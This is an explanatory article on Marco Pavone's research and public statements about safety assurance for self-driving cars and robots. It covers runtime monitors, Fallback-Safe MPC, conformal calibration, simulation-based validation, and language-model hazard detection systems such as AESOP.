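# Marco Pavone on safety assurance for autonomous vehicles and AI-driven robots

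## Who Marco Pavone is and what Pavone says about vehicle safety

Marco Pavone is a professor of aeronautics and astronautics at Stanford University and vice president of autonomous systems and physical AI research at the chipmaker NVIDIA. He works on autonomous systems, which are machines such as self-driving cars, drones and spacecraft that perceive their surroundings and decide how to move without a human operator. Much of his work concerns safety assurance, which means designing these machines so that failures are acceptably rare and producing evidence that they are.

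Pavone earned his doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2010, worked as a research technologist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and joined Stanford's faculty in 2012. He directs the university's Autonomous Systems Laboratory. Many pages, including an older NVIDIA biography, still list him as the company's director of autonomous vehicle research and an associate professor at Stanford. The newer titles come from NVIDIA's author page *Marco Pavone*, as of November 2026. His research group at NVIDIA concentrates on road vehicles but has begun to work on drones, four-legged robots and humanoids, according to the company's *Autonomous Systems and Physical AI Research (ASPIRE) Group*.

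NVIDIA employs Pavone and has a commercial stake in what he says about vehicle safety. It sells the computers that train driving software, the processors that run it inside the car, and the simulators that test it, a method Pavone recommends. In *Volvo, Mercedes And VW Turn To Nvidia For European Self-Driving Push*, Potter reported in October 2026 that Mercedes-Benz, Volvo Cars and Volkswagen's commercial vehicle arm were building on NVIDIA's hardware, though none of the European projects yet ran as a full commercial service on public roads.

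### The long tail

*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (2024), a paper that Pavone co-wrote, includes a simulated driving test in which a self-driving car comes up behind a truck carrying unlit traffic lights. The car's camera software has learned to find traffic lights from many street scenes, and it may well find these. But in those scenes, a traffic light controlled the road beneath it. If the planning software applies its usual rule for signals to these lights, the car may brake in moving traffic.

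Engineers call such a situation out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning unlike the system's training data. Any training set is finite, so some situations will always fall outside it. Adding the truck to the training data would solve that case, but road traffic has a long tail of many situations that are individually rare yet together common enough to matter for safety. In the seminar talk *Revolutionizing AV Development with Foundation Models*, Pavone's NVIDIA colleague Ivanovic (2024) put unfamiliar cities and optical illusions in this category.

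A hypothetical example shows why collecting more data helps only slowly. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of unusual situation, and each occurs at random about once in 100 million kilometres. A car will then encounter one of them about every 10,000 kilometres. After a fleet has recorded 100 million kilometres, it will still have missed about 37% of the kinds, and a car will encounter one of those roughly every 27,000 kilometres.

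Since training cannot cover every situation, much of Pavone's research deals with what a robot should do in those it was not trained for. A runtime monitor is a program that watches a robot while it operates and raises an alarm when the robot's normal software may be unreliable. The alarm triggers a fallback, a prepared safe manoeuvre such as stopping or landing, which replaces the normal plan. Many robots choose their movements by model predictive control (MPC), in which the controller plans a short stretch ahead, carries out the first step and plans again from wherever the robot has ended up. Fallback-Safe MPC, a method from Pavone and his co-authors, combines a runtime monitor, a fallback and MPC, and comes with a mathematical guarantee.

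A foundation model is a large model that developers train on broad data and reuse for many tasks, such as the language models behind ChatGPT. Foundation models are attractive for driving because they can learn about trucks and traffic lights from text and pictures on the internet, even if a fleet has never recorded a truck carrying traffic lights. Pavone and his colleagues have used them in AESOP, a system for detecting and responding to unfamiliar hazards, and in Alpamayo, NVIDIA's family of driving models.

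### Public statements, 2019 to 2026

In December 2019, before most of this research, Pavone gave an interview to the policy institute Aspen Institute Italia, published as *The self-driving car, a challenge for algorithms. Interview with Marco Pavone* (2019). He said that an examiner can assess a human driver in a few minutes, while a self-driving car needs millions of kilometres of experience because machines generalise badly. Asked when people could consider such cars safe, he answered that the field was far from consensus. He left open whether a car is safe if it has fewer accidents than a human driver, and how far it must drive, and in what traffic and weather. He added that developers would have to test the cars in every city where they meant to use them.

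In a September 2022 talk at the reinsurer Swiss Re's event on motor risk, *Open Research Challenges in Vehicle Autonomy*, Pavone (2022) gave a more technical account of the problem. He said that neural networks are only as good as their datasets. A network learns from examples collected in particular weather and at particular times of day, so it may misjudge where things are when it receives an out-of-distribution (OOD) image. The controller then acts on the wrong estimate, and the car becomes unsafe. He concluded that runtime monitors are key to machine-learning systems that deserve high confidence. He also predicted a growing role for closed-loop simulation, in which the software's actions change what it encounters next. Recorded drives can't provide this because the recording stays the same however the software steers.

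Pavone focused on foundation models in a spring 2024 talk at the GRASP Lab, the University of Pennsylvania's robotics laboratory. The abstract published by the lab lists three aims: to build the components of controllable end-to-end simulation, to design driving software that uses foundation models to handle rare events, and to keep the vehicle safe with such models in the loop. The third aim matters because a foundation model is itself a learned system and can be wrong.

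That October, Pavone joined a panel at an NVIDIA conference in Washington with Mark Rosekind, a former head of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator. According to NVIDIA's account, Rosekind described a patchwork of regulation in which federal agencies deal with the vehicle and states with its operator. Pavone said simulation lets developers test "very dangerous conditions in a repeatable and varied way", and at scale.

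Pavone explained his idea of safety most fully on 25 October 2024 in *The future of autonomous vehicles*, a Stanford Engineering podcast conversation with the Stanford professor Russ Altman. Altman asked how engineers maximise safety, and Pavone replied that they typically treat it as a constraint instead. They start from a requirement on how often the system may fail, based on how severe a failure would be and how exposed people are to it. Then they look for a design that meets the requirement and a way to validate the design "in a provable way", by which he typically meant statistical analysis, not necessarily a theorem. Within that limit, they maximise availability, the share of the time that the car can drive itself. A car that never leaves the garage meets any safety requirement, so availability matters too, but Pavone said that developers should not sacrifice safety to increase it.

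This scheme is clear, but it depends heavily on the number set at the start. Somebody has to decide how often a car may fail, and in 2019 Pavone had seen no consensus on a closely related question.

In that conversation, Pavone also gave his impression that robotaxi passengers are in awe for ten minutes and then stop thinking about the technology. That ease is a hazard in a car with driver assistance, where a person must stay ready to take over, and he wanted engineers to tell the public plainly what the systems cannot do. Data is harder to get for spacecraft, his other subject, because a company can collect road data by driving around, but there is no large set of recorded landings on Jupiter's moons.

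In March 2025, Pavone spoke about local driving customs on the podcast Everyday AI. According to the host's paraphrase in Everyday AI's *The key to autonomous driving*, Pavone said that drivers in northern Italy flash their headlights to mean "go ahead", while drivers farther south do it to warn others to keep out of the way. A car that has learned one custom can misread the other, so each new region requires more local data. On 11 June 2025, Pavone appeared on the podcast of his employer, NVIDIA, where simulation was again the main topic. According to the published description of NVIDIA AI Podcast's *NVIDIA’s Marco Pavone on AI Simulation* (2025), the episode covers how high-fidelity simulation and digital twins, which are virtual copies of real places or machines, improve testing and reduce risk on the road.

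Pavone made the commercial case in an article on level 4 automation for NVIDIA's blog, and the company promoted the article with a video in November 2025. A level 4 car does all the driving within a set area, such as one city, and needs no human to step in. Pavone recommends guardrails at the design, deployment and validation stages, including a second, modular set of driving software that checks the single large network in charge of the car. He also writes that level 4 driving removes human error, "the cause of the vast majority of crashes". It does remove the human driver's errors, but software makes errors of its own, as with the truck. The article gives no comparison of crash rates, which is needed to show how many lives replacing human drivers with software would save.

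In 2026 Pavone turned to models that reason in words before they act. NVIDIA's *Reinventing Autonomy With Reasoning AI* (2026), the programme for an event in Denver on 4 June, lists his talk as "The ChatGPT Moment for Autonomous Driving". In *Reasoning Models for Physical AI*, written for a summer school the same year, he promised an overview of these models and still counted safety and real-world deployment among the open challenges. In November, in NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026), he and Boris Ivanovic addressed the practical problem of fitting a reasoning model on the car's own computer and getting its answers in time.

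### What a pass in simulation is worth

Nearly all of these statements mention simulation, and the basic argument for it is strong. Pavone's level 4 article says that testing a car in every possible situation by physical driving alone would take decades, if it were possible at all. A rough calculation supports this. To show with 95% confidence that a car has fewer than one serious failure per 100 million kilometres, a company would have to drive about 300 million kilometres without one. That would take a hundred cars thirty years at 100,000 kilometres per car per year, and after a substantial change to the software, the earlier kilometres might no longer count as evidence. In a simulator, the company can simulate a child running into the road ten thousand times, vary the light and the speed, and give the next version of the software exactly the same test.

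A failure in such a test gives engineers something definite to investigate, but a pass shows only that the software coped with the simulator's version of the road. In the Swiss Re talk, Pavone said existing simulators have good physics and graphics, but questioned whether they simulate human driving realistically. For example, a simulated driver who always gives way will make a timid merging manoeuvre look safe.

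Pavone told Altman that his team had fed American police and crash reports into a language model to generate starting points for simulated scenes, so that the scenes would stay close to real events. This is a sensible way to avoid absurd scenarios, but crash reports mostly record human drivers' mistakes, so they are unlikely to include errors that people rarely make, such as braking for a traffic light on the back of a truck.

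On the Washington panel, Rosekind was concerned about who runs the tests. MITRE, a US government-sponsored nonprofit research organisation, had just announced a shared virtual and physical test platform with Mcity, the University of Michigan's proving ground for automated vehicles. Rosekind welcomed it as a chance to create "an independent, neutral setting to test safety assurance". Carmakers would then no longer be the only judges of their own simulations. The platform is not fully independent, though, because its sensor simulation relies on NVIDIA software.

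A simulator can be inaccurate even if its owner is neutral. Pavone addresses accuracy most directly in *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang et al., 2025), a paper he wrote with six NVIDIA colleagues. The paper warns that developers who treat simulated results as equivalent to real ones can get misleading estimates. It proposes measuring how well the simulator predicts real-world results and weighting simulated results accordingly.

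Their method starts with paired tests. The developers drive a scenario on the road and record a safety measure, for instance the shortest time to collision. They then replay the same scenario in the simulator and record the simulated value. The pairs show how the two values move together. After that the developers run many more logged scenarios in the simulator alone, and use the extra results to sharpen their estimate of the real average. With $n$ paired tests and $k$ simulated ones, the variance of the best such estimate, which measures its statistical uncertainty, is

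$$\frac{1}{n}\left(1-\frac{k}{k+n}\,\rho^2\right)\mathrm{Var}(F)$$

Here $\mathrm{Var}(F)$ is the spread of the real measurements, and $\rho$ is the correlation between simulated and real values. It is 0 if they have no linear relation and 1 if they have a perfect positive one. When simulated runs are plentiful and the correlation is 0.9, about 190 paired tests give the same precision as 1,000 road tests without simulation. At 0.3 the developers still need about 910, and at 0 no amount of simulation helps. The simulator can be useful even if it is consistently wrong. If it always makes the car look a little too safe, for example, the method uses the paired tests to estimate that error and subtract it. Luo and colleagues tried the method on driving data and on a four-legged robot, and found that it consistently reduced the uncertainty.

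The method works well for estimating average performance on ordinary roads, but less well for the very dangerous conditions that Pavone emphasised in Washington. It assumes that the simulated scenarios come from the same mix of conditions as the real ones, which is not true of scenes picked for their danger. It also needs real drives to pair with the simulated ones, and few or none exist for the rarest hazards. According to the paper, estimating an average is only one part of validation, and developers must also measure the rare extremes and target known kinds of failure.

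## A runtime monitor with a proved safety guarantee

Testing can't cover the rarest hazards, so a self-driving car also needs protection against its own mistakes while it drives. Its planning software works from an estimate of where the car is, where everyone else is and what they will do next. Uncertainty-aware planning means choosing movements that are acceptable even if the estimate is somewhat wrong. If the software places a cyclist three metres away but may be off by a metre, the planner should leave room for a cyclist at two metres.

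### Measuring risk

A planner that compares uncertain outcomes has to reduce each set of possible costs to a single number. In *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, Majumdar and Pavone (2017) asked which number it should be. Engineers most often use the average cost, but a plan with a low average cost can still carry a risk of crashing that few passengers would accept. Planning for the worst case is too cautious, because the car would never drive.

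To find something in between, Majumdar and Pavone imagine a government agency that makes a robot's owner deposit enough money to cover the damage the robot may do. The size of the deposit is the measure of risk. They propose six axioms for it:

- Monotonicity: if one robot costs at least as much as another whatever happens, its deposit is at least as large.
- Translation invariance: a certain extra cost raises the deposit by exactly that amount.
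- Positive homogeneity: if every cost doubles, the deposit doubles.
- Subadditivity: two robots together need no more than the sum of their separate deposits, since one may do well when the other does badly.
- Comonotone additivity: if their costs always rise and fall together, they need exactly that sum.
- Law invariance: only the probabilities of the costs matter, not which events cause them.

Some popular measures break these rules. One adds the variance of the costs to their average. Suppose one controller costs 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability, and another costs 2, 2, 3 or 4 in the same four situations. The first never costs more, but it scores 3.75 and the second about 3.44, so a robot minimizing this score picks the second.

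Value at risk is the cost that the robot will exceed with no more than a chosen probability. It ignores how large the costs above that threshold are. In another of the paper's examples, two options have nearly the same ordinary costs, but each has a 20% chance of a higher cost, which is 3 for the first option and 10 billion for the second. With the chosen probability at 30%, value at risk is slightly lower for the second option. Conditional value at risk, the average cost over the worst 30% of cases, satisfies all six axioms and comes to about 2.7 for the first option and 6.7 billion for the second.

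A limit on the probability of failure has the same weakness as value at risk, because it treats a scraped bumper and a fatal crash alike if both count as failures. Majumdar and Pavone accept such limits for yes-or-no events such as hitting an obstacle. The guarantee described below is a limit of this kind.

### Judging an error by its effect on the robot

Pavone and eight Stanford colleagues applied a similar concern for consequences to OOD data in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma et al., 2022). They observe that machine-learning researchers usually measure how much accuracy a model loses on individual unfamiliar inputs. But a robot acts on the model's outputs, and its inputs arrive in long, related sequences. For example, a car that encounters rain will probably see rain in the next thousand images too.

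The main example is a delivery drone. If its camera software misses a distant bird of an unfamiliar breed, probably nothing happens, but if it misses a nearby tree, the drone may crash. A monitor that uses only the image can't determine how much the error matters, because that also depends on the drone's speed, position and plan. The response can also be dangerous, since a drone that lands whenever it is unsure may come down on a busy road.

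The authors therefore want engineers to design the monitor, the planner and the fallback together. They considered provable safety nearly impossible for such robots without restrictive assumptions, and wrote that few researchers had worked on certifying a monitor and its fallback as one system.

### How Fallback-Safe MPC plans

Three of the nine authors, Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, then built such a system. Their 2023 paper, *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, considers a robot that needs a neural network to see where it is and loses this information when the network fails.

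The engineer first decides how large a perception error the planner should tolerate. In the example of an aircraft taxiing along a runway, the planner must tolerate errors by the camera software of up to 1.3 metres in distance from the centre line and up to 7 degrees in heading. Any larger error counts as a perception failure. A larger tolerance forces the planner to keep wider margins all the time, while a smaller one leads to more alarms.

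The engineer also specifies a recovery set, a set of states in which the robot can stay safe indefinitely using only the sensors that still work after the network fails. For the aircraft, this means standing still on the runway, because braking requires no camera. For the drone, it means having landed somewhere other than the road.

At every time step, the planner computes two plans that start with the same movement. The nominal plan continues the task. The fallback plan brings the robot into the recovery set within a fixed number of steps, without using the network. Since the current estimate may be slightly wrong and wind may push the robot, the planner works out every state the robot could reach under the fallback plan. All of these states must be safe, and the final ones must lie in the recovery set. If the best movement for the task would leave no such fallback, the planner has to choose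 a different one.

After the robot makes the shared first movement, it can still use the rest of the fallback plan. If there is no alarm, the planner can always find a valid plan at the next step by reusing the old fallback and adding one more step of staying in the recovery set. If there is an alarm, the robot can't trust its newest estimate, so it follows the fallback it computed one step earlier. The paper uses this to prove that the robot never leaves its safety limits, provided it had a fallback at the start and the alarm comes no later than the first perception failure.

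The proof also assumes that the engineer has a correct model of how the robot moves, that disturbances such as wind stay within known bounds, and that the remaining sensors are accurate. For robots with nonlinear dynamics, an approximate version checks a random sample of disturbances instead of all of them, which weakens the proof.

The benefit of the second plan was clear in a simulation where a drone had to cross a road without landing on it. With Fallback-Safe MPC, the drone kept a landing spot on the near side within reach, slowed down, and crossed once it had found a safe way to reach the far side. With a simpler controller that looked for a fallback only after the camera software had failed, the drone came down on the road. Fallback-Safe MPC had a perfect alarm in these drone tests.

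### Setting the alarm

A real alarm has to work from an indirect signal. The monitor uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. It rebuilds familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the size of the error serves as an anomaly score. The monitor needs a threshold to turn that score into an alarm.

They set the alarm threshold by conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past examples to choose a threshold with a guaranteed error rate. The procedure comes from *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021), another paper Pavone co-wrote. It requires the past examples and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that any order of them is equally likely. Successive moments in one run don't meet this condition, because an image taken in heavy rain usually follows another image of heavy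 rain.

Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone avoid the problem by taking from each recorded run only the first moment at which the perception error exceeds the tolerance. The runs are independent, so these moments are too. No other moments matter for the proof, which only requires an alarm by the first failure.

Let $|A|$ be the number of recorded runs in which perception failed, and let $\delta$ be the share of failures that the engineer is willing to miss. For each new anomaly score, the monitor counts how many of the recorded failures had a higher score and computes

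$$q=\frac{\text{number of recorded failures with a higher score}+1}{|A|+1}$$

It raises the alarm if $q\le 1-\delta$, settling ties at random. With 49 recorded failures and $\delta=0.08$, the alarm sounds whenever the new score is above the fourth-lowest of the 49. If a new failure comes from the same conditions, its score is equally likely to take any of the 50 places in the ranking, so it has a $4/50$, or 8%, chance of landing in the lowest four, where the alarm misses it. The theorem adds $1/50$ to this as a margin for the small sample.

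The result for the whole system is

$$P(\text{safe})\;\ge\;1-\delta-\frac{1}{|A|+1}-\mathrm{TV}$$

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far the failures met in deployment differ statistically from those in calibration. It is 0 if the two follow the same distribution and 1 if they have nothing in common. With 49 failures, $\delta=0.08$ and no shift, the robot stays safe throughout a run with a probability of at least 90%. A shift of 0.05 lowers this to 85%.

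The formula also determines how many failures an engineer must record. For a total risk of 5%, $1/(|A|+1)$ has to be below 0.05, so calibration needs more than 19 failures. With fewer, the monitor can meet the guarantee only by always sounding the alarm. The method still needs very few examples. Luo and colleagues show that the number grows in proportion to $1/\epsilon$ for a permitted miss rate $\epsilon$, whereas a standard statistical guarantee needs a number that grows with $1/\epsilon^2$.

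### What the guarantee covers

The TV term is the main restriction. Sinha and colleagues say that no one can bound it tightly without further assumptions. They can set it to zero if the mix of conditions stays the same and the calibration runs use the same planner and a perfect alarm. That suits a company that takes an aircraft trained on American runways to Europe and makes some trial runs there first. But if an unexpected hazard causes failures that look nothing like the recorded ones, TV may be close to 1, and the formula then gives no useful guarantee. So the method's guarantee covers unfamiliar conditions that engineers have sampled in advance, which are only part of the long tail.

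The 90% is also an average over possible sets of calibration runs. With 49 failures and $\delta=0.08$, about one set in four would by chance produce a threshold that misses more than 10% of failures. Misses may also cluster. Luo and colleagues point out that this matters little to a single driver, who will rarely meet two dangerous situations, but more to a company with a large fleet, where one kind of weather could cause many alarms to fail at once. They found no strong clustering in two sets of real driving data.

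The bound is pessimistic in one respect, because it allows for a perception failure on every run. If perception fails on only a third of runs, a 10% chance of missing a failure means the risk of an undetected failure is about 3.3% per run.

That is still far too high for road traffic. Suppose a car makes trips of 10 kilometres, and its perception fails on one trip in 1,000. To keep serious failures below one per 100 million kilometres, the alarm could miss at most one perception failure in 10,000. Calibration would need more than 9,999 recorded failures, and a fleet would have to drive about 100 million kilometres to collect them. A simulator could supply them much faster, but any difference between the simulator and the road would add to the TV term.

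### The taxiing test

Tests of the complete system used X-Plane 11, a realistic flight simulator. A network trained on 40,000 images, all from clear mornings, estimated the aircraft's position on the runway from camera images. The aircraft had to stay within 6 metres of the centre line. In 20 runs without the safety system, rain began partway through and the aircraft left the runway every time.

The main test used randomly drawn conditions, with 100 runs for calibration and 900 for testing. About a third of the runs included trouble such as darkness, rain, snow or a blurred camera, which set in after 13 to 19 seconds and grew worse over the next five. The paper doesn't give the number of failures among the 100 calibration runs, though about 33 of those runs probably had bad conditions.

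The share of missed failures stayed within the theoretical bound at every setting. At a total risk of 5%, the false alarm rate was close to zero. At 10%, the paper reports no run in which the aircraft left the runway, and over 80% of the runs that the fallback stopped would otherwise have ended in failure.

These figures support the calibration method well, but they come from one simulated task in which the recovery set is easy to reach, because an aircraft alone on a runway can brake. A car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway may be hit from behind, so its recovery set would have to be something like the hard shoulder. Reaching that without working cameras is much harder than braking. The planner also can't return to normal operation after an alarm, even if the rain stops. AESOP, the language-model system covered in the next section, extends this planner.

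### Unfamiliar inputs and actual errors

The anomaly score measures how unfamiliar an image is, not whether the network has made a mistake. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that researchers who design monitors have confused the two. A network often handles unfamiliar images correctly. In one of their examples, brightening a set of photographs lowered a classifier's accuracy by about 13 percentage points, but it still got more than 80% right. A monitor that rejects all the brightened images therefore throws away mostly correct answers. A network can also misread an image that closely resembles its training data, which is more dangerous because an OOD detector will let the error through.

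Guérin and colleagues compared the two standards on 27 OOD datasets with two networks and six monitoring methods. They concluded that very good OOD results can give a false impression of safety, and that ranking monitors by those results doesn't show which catches errors best. A later paper makes the same criticism in its title, *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025).

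Much of this objection does not apply to Fallback-Safe MPC, which sets the threshold by comparing the score with measured perception errors, so the guarantee holds however poorly the score tracks them. A poor score does make the robot less useful. If the score were unrelated to the errors, a threshold that caught 92% of failures would also trigger the alarm at about 92% of ordinary moments.

A perception error also does not always lead to harm. In the taxiing test, up to a fifth of the stops were needless. The false-alarm rate was close to zero despite these stops, because a stop counted as a false alarm only in a run where perception never failed. If an aircraft misjudged its position by more than 1.3 metres and stopped, the stop counted as a correct alarm even if the aircraft would have stayed on the runway. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge the needless stops, attribute them to the imperfect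 OOD score, and leave it to future work to build monitors that respond only to errors with consequences.

Pavone and other colleagues had already tried this for a different part of the driving software. *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2022) describes a detector that monitors the network that predicts where other road users will go. Suppose the network predicts that a neighbouring car will stay in its lane. The error is harmless if that car turns away, but dangerous if it turns into the self-driving car's path. The detector tells these cases apart using the planner's cost function, which rises when a collision becomes more likely. It samples many predicted futures, calculates the cost of each, and raises an alarm if the actual cost is higher than nearly all of them.

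The test used 2,568 short stretches of simulated driving, which the researchers had labelled by eye. At its best setting, the detector raised false alarms on 8.4% of the harmless stretches and missed 7.9% of the harmful ones. It did much better than an alarm based only on how unlikely the other car's movement was, which had rates of 45.9% and 24.5%. But only 3.5% of the stretches were harmful, so the detector's rates still imply about five false alarms for every two correct ones, too many for passengers to tolerate for long if each alarm stopped the car.

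This detector also has a mathematical guarantee. In the test, the version designed to miss at most 5% of anomalies missed 13.9%. The mathematics was correct, but the theorem defined an anomaly as a cost in the top 5% of those predicted, while the people labelling the data considered many less extreme cases harmful. The tolerance in Fallback-Safe MPC carries a similar risk, since an engineer has to choose it before the proof can begin.

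### Recent work by other groups

Researchers outside Pavone's group have since examined what can go wrong after a monitor detects a problem. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) stresses that an alarm is useless if it comes too late for a safe response, and recommends giving every monitored condition a deadline. Fallback-Safe MPC addresses this by always keeping a fallback within reach. It has less protection against the shared failures described in *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning. A single timing or sensing fault can make both the monitor and the fallback fail, which could leave the taxiing aircraft with no accurate speed reading to brake by. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) adds that the logic for handing control between systems can also fail, and that research on safety algorithms pays too little attention to this.

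*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) instead presents a method that corrects the perception output so that the car can keep driving. In 54 simulated scenarios, the car drove safely in 9 with the uncorrected software and collided or left its lane in the other 45. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe. In the remaining 12, the perception errors fell outside the range the researchers had estimated from data, so their safety theorem no longer applied.

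## Language models that detect and respond to unfamiliar hazards

Fallback-Safe MPC reacts when the camera software misjudges the robot's position, but not when every measurement is right and the robot is still about to do something dangerous. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* gives the example of an air taxi that correctly locates its landing pad, predicts a good landing, and comes down on a burning building. Nothing in the aircraft has malfunctioned, but its software has no variable for fire in the building below.

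Pavone and his co-authors call this a semantic failure because the danger comes from the meaning of the scene, not from a component error. The idea comes from *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (2023), by Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues, which defined a semantic anomaly as an unusual combination of individually familiar things. Examples include the truck carrying traffic lights and a picture of a stop sign on a roadside billboard, both of which had confused Tesla cars on real roads.

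Elhafsi and his co-authors tested whether a language model could spot such combinations. Twice a second, their monitor used an object detector to turn the camera image into a list of phrases. A language model then assessed whether each object on the list was common on the road and whether it could make the car do something unsafe. In simulated driving, the monitor caught 92% of 50 anomalies. An anomaly counted as caught if the monitor flagged it at any moment while it was in view, so the monitor usually had several attempts. It also raised false alarms at 22% of ordinary moments, or about one every two seconds.

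Most of the mistakes came from the object detector, which sometimes described a real stop sign as a picture on a billboard. With correct descriptions, the language model caught all 50 anomalies and the false-alarm rate fell to 8%. However, in two cases the researchers examined, listing the same objects in a different order reversed the model's answer. The model also caught only 9% of the object detector's mistakes, while a conventional OOD detector with a similar false-alarm rate caught 80%, so a robot needs both kinds of monitor.

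Elhafsi and colleagues did not work out what the car should do after an alarm, or while it waits for the language model's output. A model that writes out its reasoning can take many seconds to respond, and a car at 100 km/h travels 28 metres every second.

### How AESOP gains time

AESOP, which Sinha, Elhafsi, Agia, Foutter, Schmerling and Pavone published in 2024, deals with the delay of querying a large language model by pairing it with a small one. The small model quickly checks every scene for anything unfamiliar. The system queries the large model only when the small one finds something, and the planner keeps several courses of action available to the robot until the answer arrives.

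The quick check relies on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text or image, so that similar meanings lie close together. The developers take scenes from trips on which the robot worked well, describe each in words, and store the embeddings $e_1,\dots,e_N$. In operation, the robot computes an embedding $e_t$ of the current scene in the same way and gives it an anomaly score:

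$$s(e_t)=-\max_i\frac{e_i^{\top}e_t}{\lVert e_i\rVert\,\lVert e_t\rVert}$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A scene the robot has met before scores −1, and the score rises as the closest match gets worse. To set the threshold, the developers score each stored scene against all the others and take the 95th percentile of those scores.

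The description includes the robot's task and the relations between objects. In a test with a real drone, normal experience included other drones on the ground, but a drone on the landing pad triggered the alarm.

The large model then receives the description and a list of fallbacks, and selects either a fallback or the option to continue. Each fallback leads to its own recovery set, such as a field or a car park where the drone can land. Before any alarm, the planner computes a route to every available recovery set and makes these routes identical for the first $K$ time steps, where $K$ is the longest the large model should need to respond. After an alarm, the robot can therefore move for $K$ steps without ruling out any fallback. In the simulations, the drone slowed down and descended while it waited. If the large model selects the option to continue, the robot resumes its task, which Fallback-Safe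 MPC does not allow.

If the planner has a valid plan at the start and the large model always responds within $K$ steps, the theorem guarantees that the robot stays within its safety limits and always has at least one fallback within reach. If the model picks a fallback, the robot reaches that fallback's recovery set within $T+1$ steps of the alarm, where $T$ is the length of the plan, and stays there. The proof is similar to the one for Fallback-Safe MPC.

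The theorem is weaker than the earlier one in one respect, because it assumes that the robot moves exactly as its model predicts, with no allowance for wind or other disturbances. In the test with the real drone, the planner's model did not account for air rebounding from the surface below, which pushed the drone upwards as it tried to land on its alternative pad.

### What AESOP achieved

The main test simulated 500 drone flights in which a hazard appeared at a random moment. AESOP reached the fallback that the language model had chosen every time. The success rate was 23% for a version of Fallback-Safe MPC that carried on as normal until the language model answered, and 15% for a planner that looked for a fallback only after the answer. AESOP's result mostly confirms that the software does what the theorem predicts, while the other results show how dangerous it is to ignore the language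 model's delay.

All these flights assumed that the answer would take at most 1.5 seconds, a figure from another group's work with GPT-4. When the AESOP researchers had GPT-4 write out its reasoning, it took 18.9 seconds on average. The faster models made more mistakes:

| Model | Job | Mean time | Dangers caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPNet | Quick check | 0.028 s | 69% | 5% |
| Mistral | Quick check | 0.32 s | 95% | 5% |
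| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Choosing a response | 3.1 s | 82% | 28% |
| GPT-4 | Choosing a response | 18.9 s | 89% | 10% |

The accuracy figures for the quick check come from simulated driving, and those for choosing a response come from written descriptions of air-taxi flights. The quick check was also tested on the air-taxi descriptions, where MPNet, a small model, correctly classified 93% of scenes as normal or anomalous, against 86% for GPT-4 with written reasoning. MPNet probably did better because it could compare each scene with the aircraft's past experience. It did worse than the larger Mistral on driving scenes, which contain more objects. Both models' driving results depended on corrected object descriptions. With the object detector's raw output, Mistral's accuracy was only about 70%.

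For the real drone, the researchers used GPT-3.5 Turbo and set $K$ to 4.3 seconds, which was long enough for 95% of the 500 replies they timed. No reply came late during the demonstration, but about one in twenty would in regular use, and the theorem does not cover late replies. A car at 100 km/h travels about 120 metres in 4.3 seconds and over 500 metres in 18.9 seconds, and it would have to keep all its fallbacks within reach the whole way.

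The theorem also guarantees only that the robot reaches the chosen fallback, not that the choice is right. In the air-taxi test, GPT-4 chose to continue in 11% of the hazardous cases. The theorem would still hold if the aircraft followed this advice and landed on the burning building. If the quick check caught 95% of hazards, GPT-4 flagged 89% of those, and their misses were independent, AESOP would respond to about 85% of hazards. The test covered only the choice between continuing and falling back, so it did not measure how often GPT-4 would choose the wrong fallback.

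### False alarms

At 10 frames a second, a threshold that flags 5% of normal frames flags 30 frames a minute. Successive frames are nearly identical, so flagged frames come in clusters. If each cluster lasts three seconds, the 30 frames amount to one alarm a minute, or 60 an hour. The large model would dismiss most of these alarms. But if it mistook 10% of them for hazards, as GPT-4 did with harmless anomalies in the air-taxi test, the vehicle would abandon its trip six times an hour.

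The false-alarm rate stays at 5% only when normal scenes resemble the stored ones. The researchers also tested CLIP, which makes embeddings directly from images and so needs no object detector. In simulated driving, its false-alarm rate was 5% when the stored scenes included the test routes, but 57% when they came only from other routes, because CLIP responds to how a street looks as well as to what it means. With Mistral's text embeddings the rate rose less, from 5% to 19%, but that is still a serious problem for a company that wants to open a service in a new city.

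One remedy is to set the threshold for whole runs instead of single frames. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) did this for robot arms controlled by a generative policy, a network that produces movements directly from what the robot senses. Its monitor, Sentinel, compares each new plan with the overlapping part of the previous one and adds up the differences, since a policy whose plans keep changing is likely to fail. If developers set the threshold for a 5% rate, this check has at most a 5% chance of raising a false alarm during an entire successful run. Sentinel also uses a vision-language model, which takes in both images and text, to check video for failures in which the robot steadily does the wrong thing. The model took 14 seconds on average to reply, but the delay matters less for such slow failures. Sentinel caught over 97% of failures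 in tests, though it doesn't guarantee that it will catch them. The results also support Guérin and colleagues' point that unfamiliar inputs often cause no error. Robots closing boxes of unfamiliar sizes still succeeded in 41% of runs, and monitors based on image embeddings raised a false alarm in every one of those successful runs.

### Preparing fallbacks in advance

AESOP can only choose among recovery sets that an engineer has defined, and it does not check whether the route to them is dangerous. A drone might avoid a burning building but land on a roof full of people. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) describes FORTRESS, a system that finds its own landing sites and does most of the slow computation before anything goes wrong.

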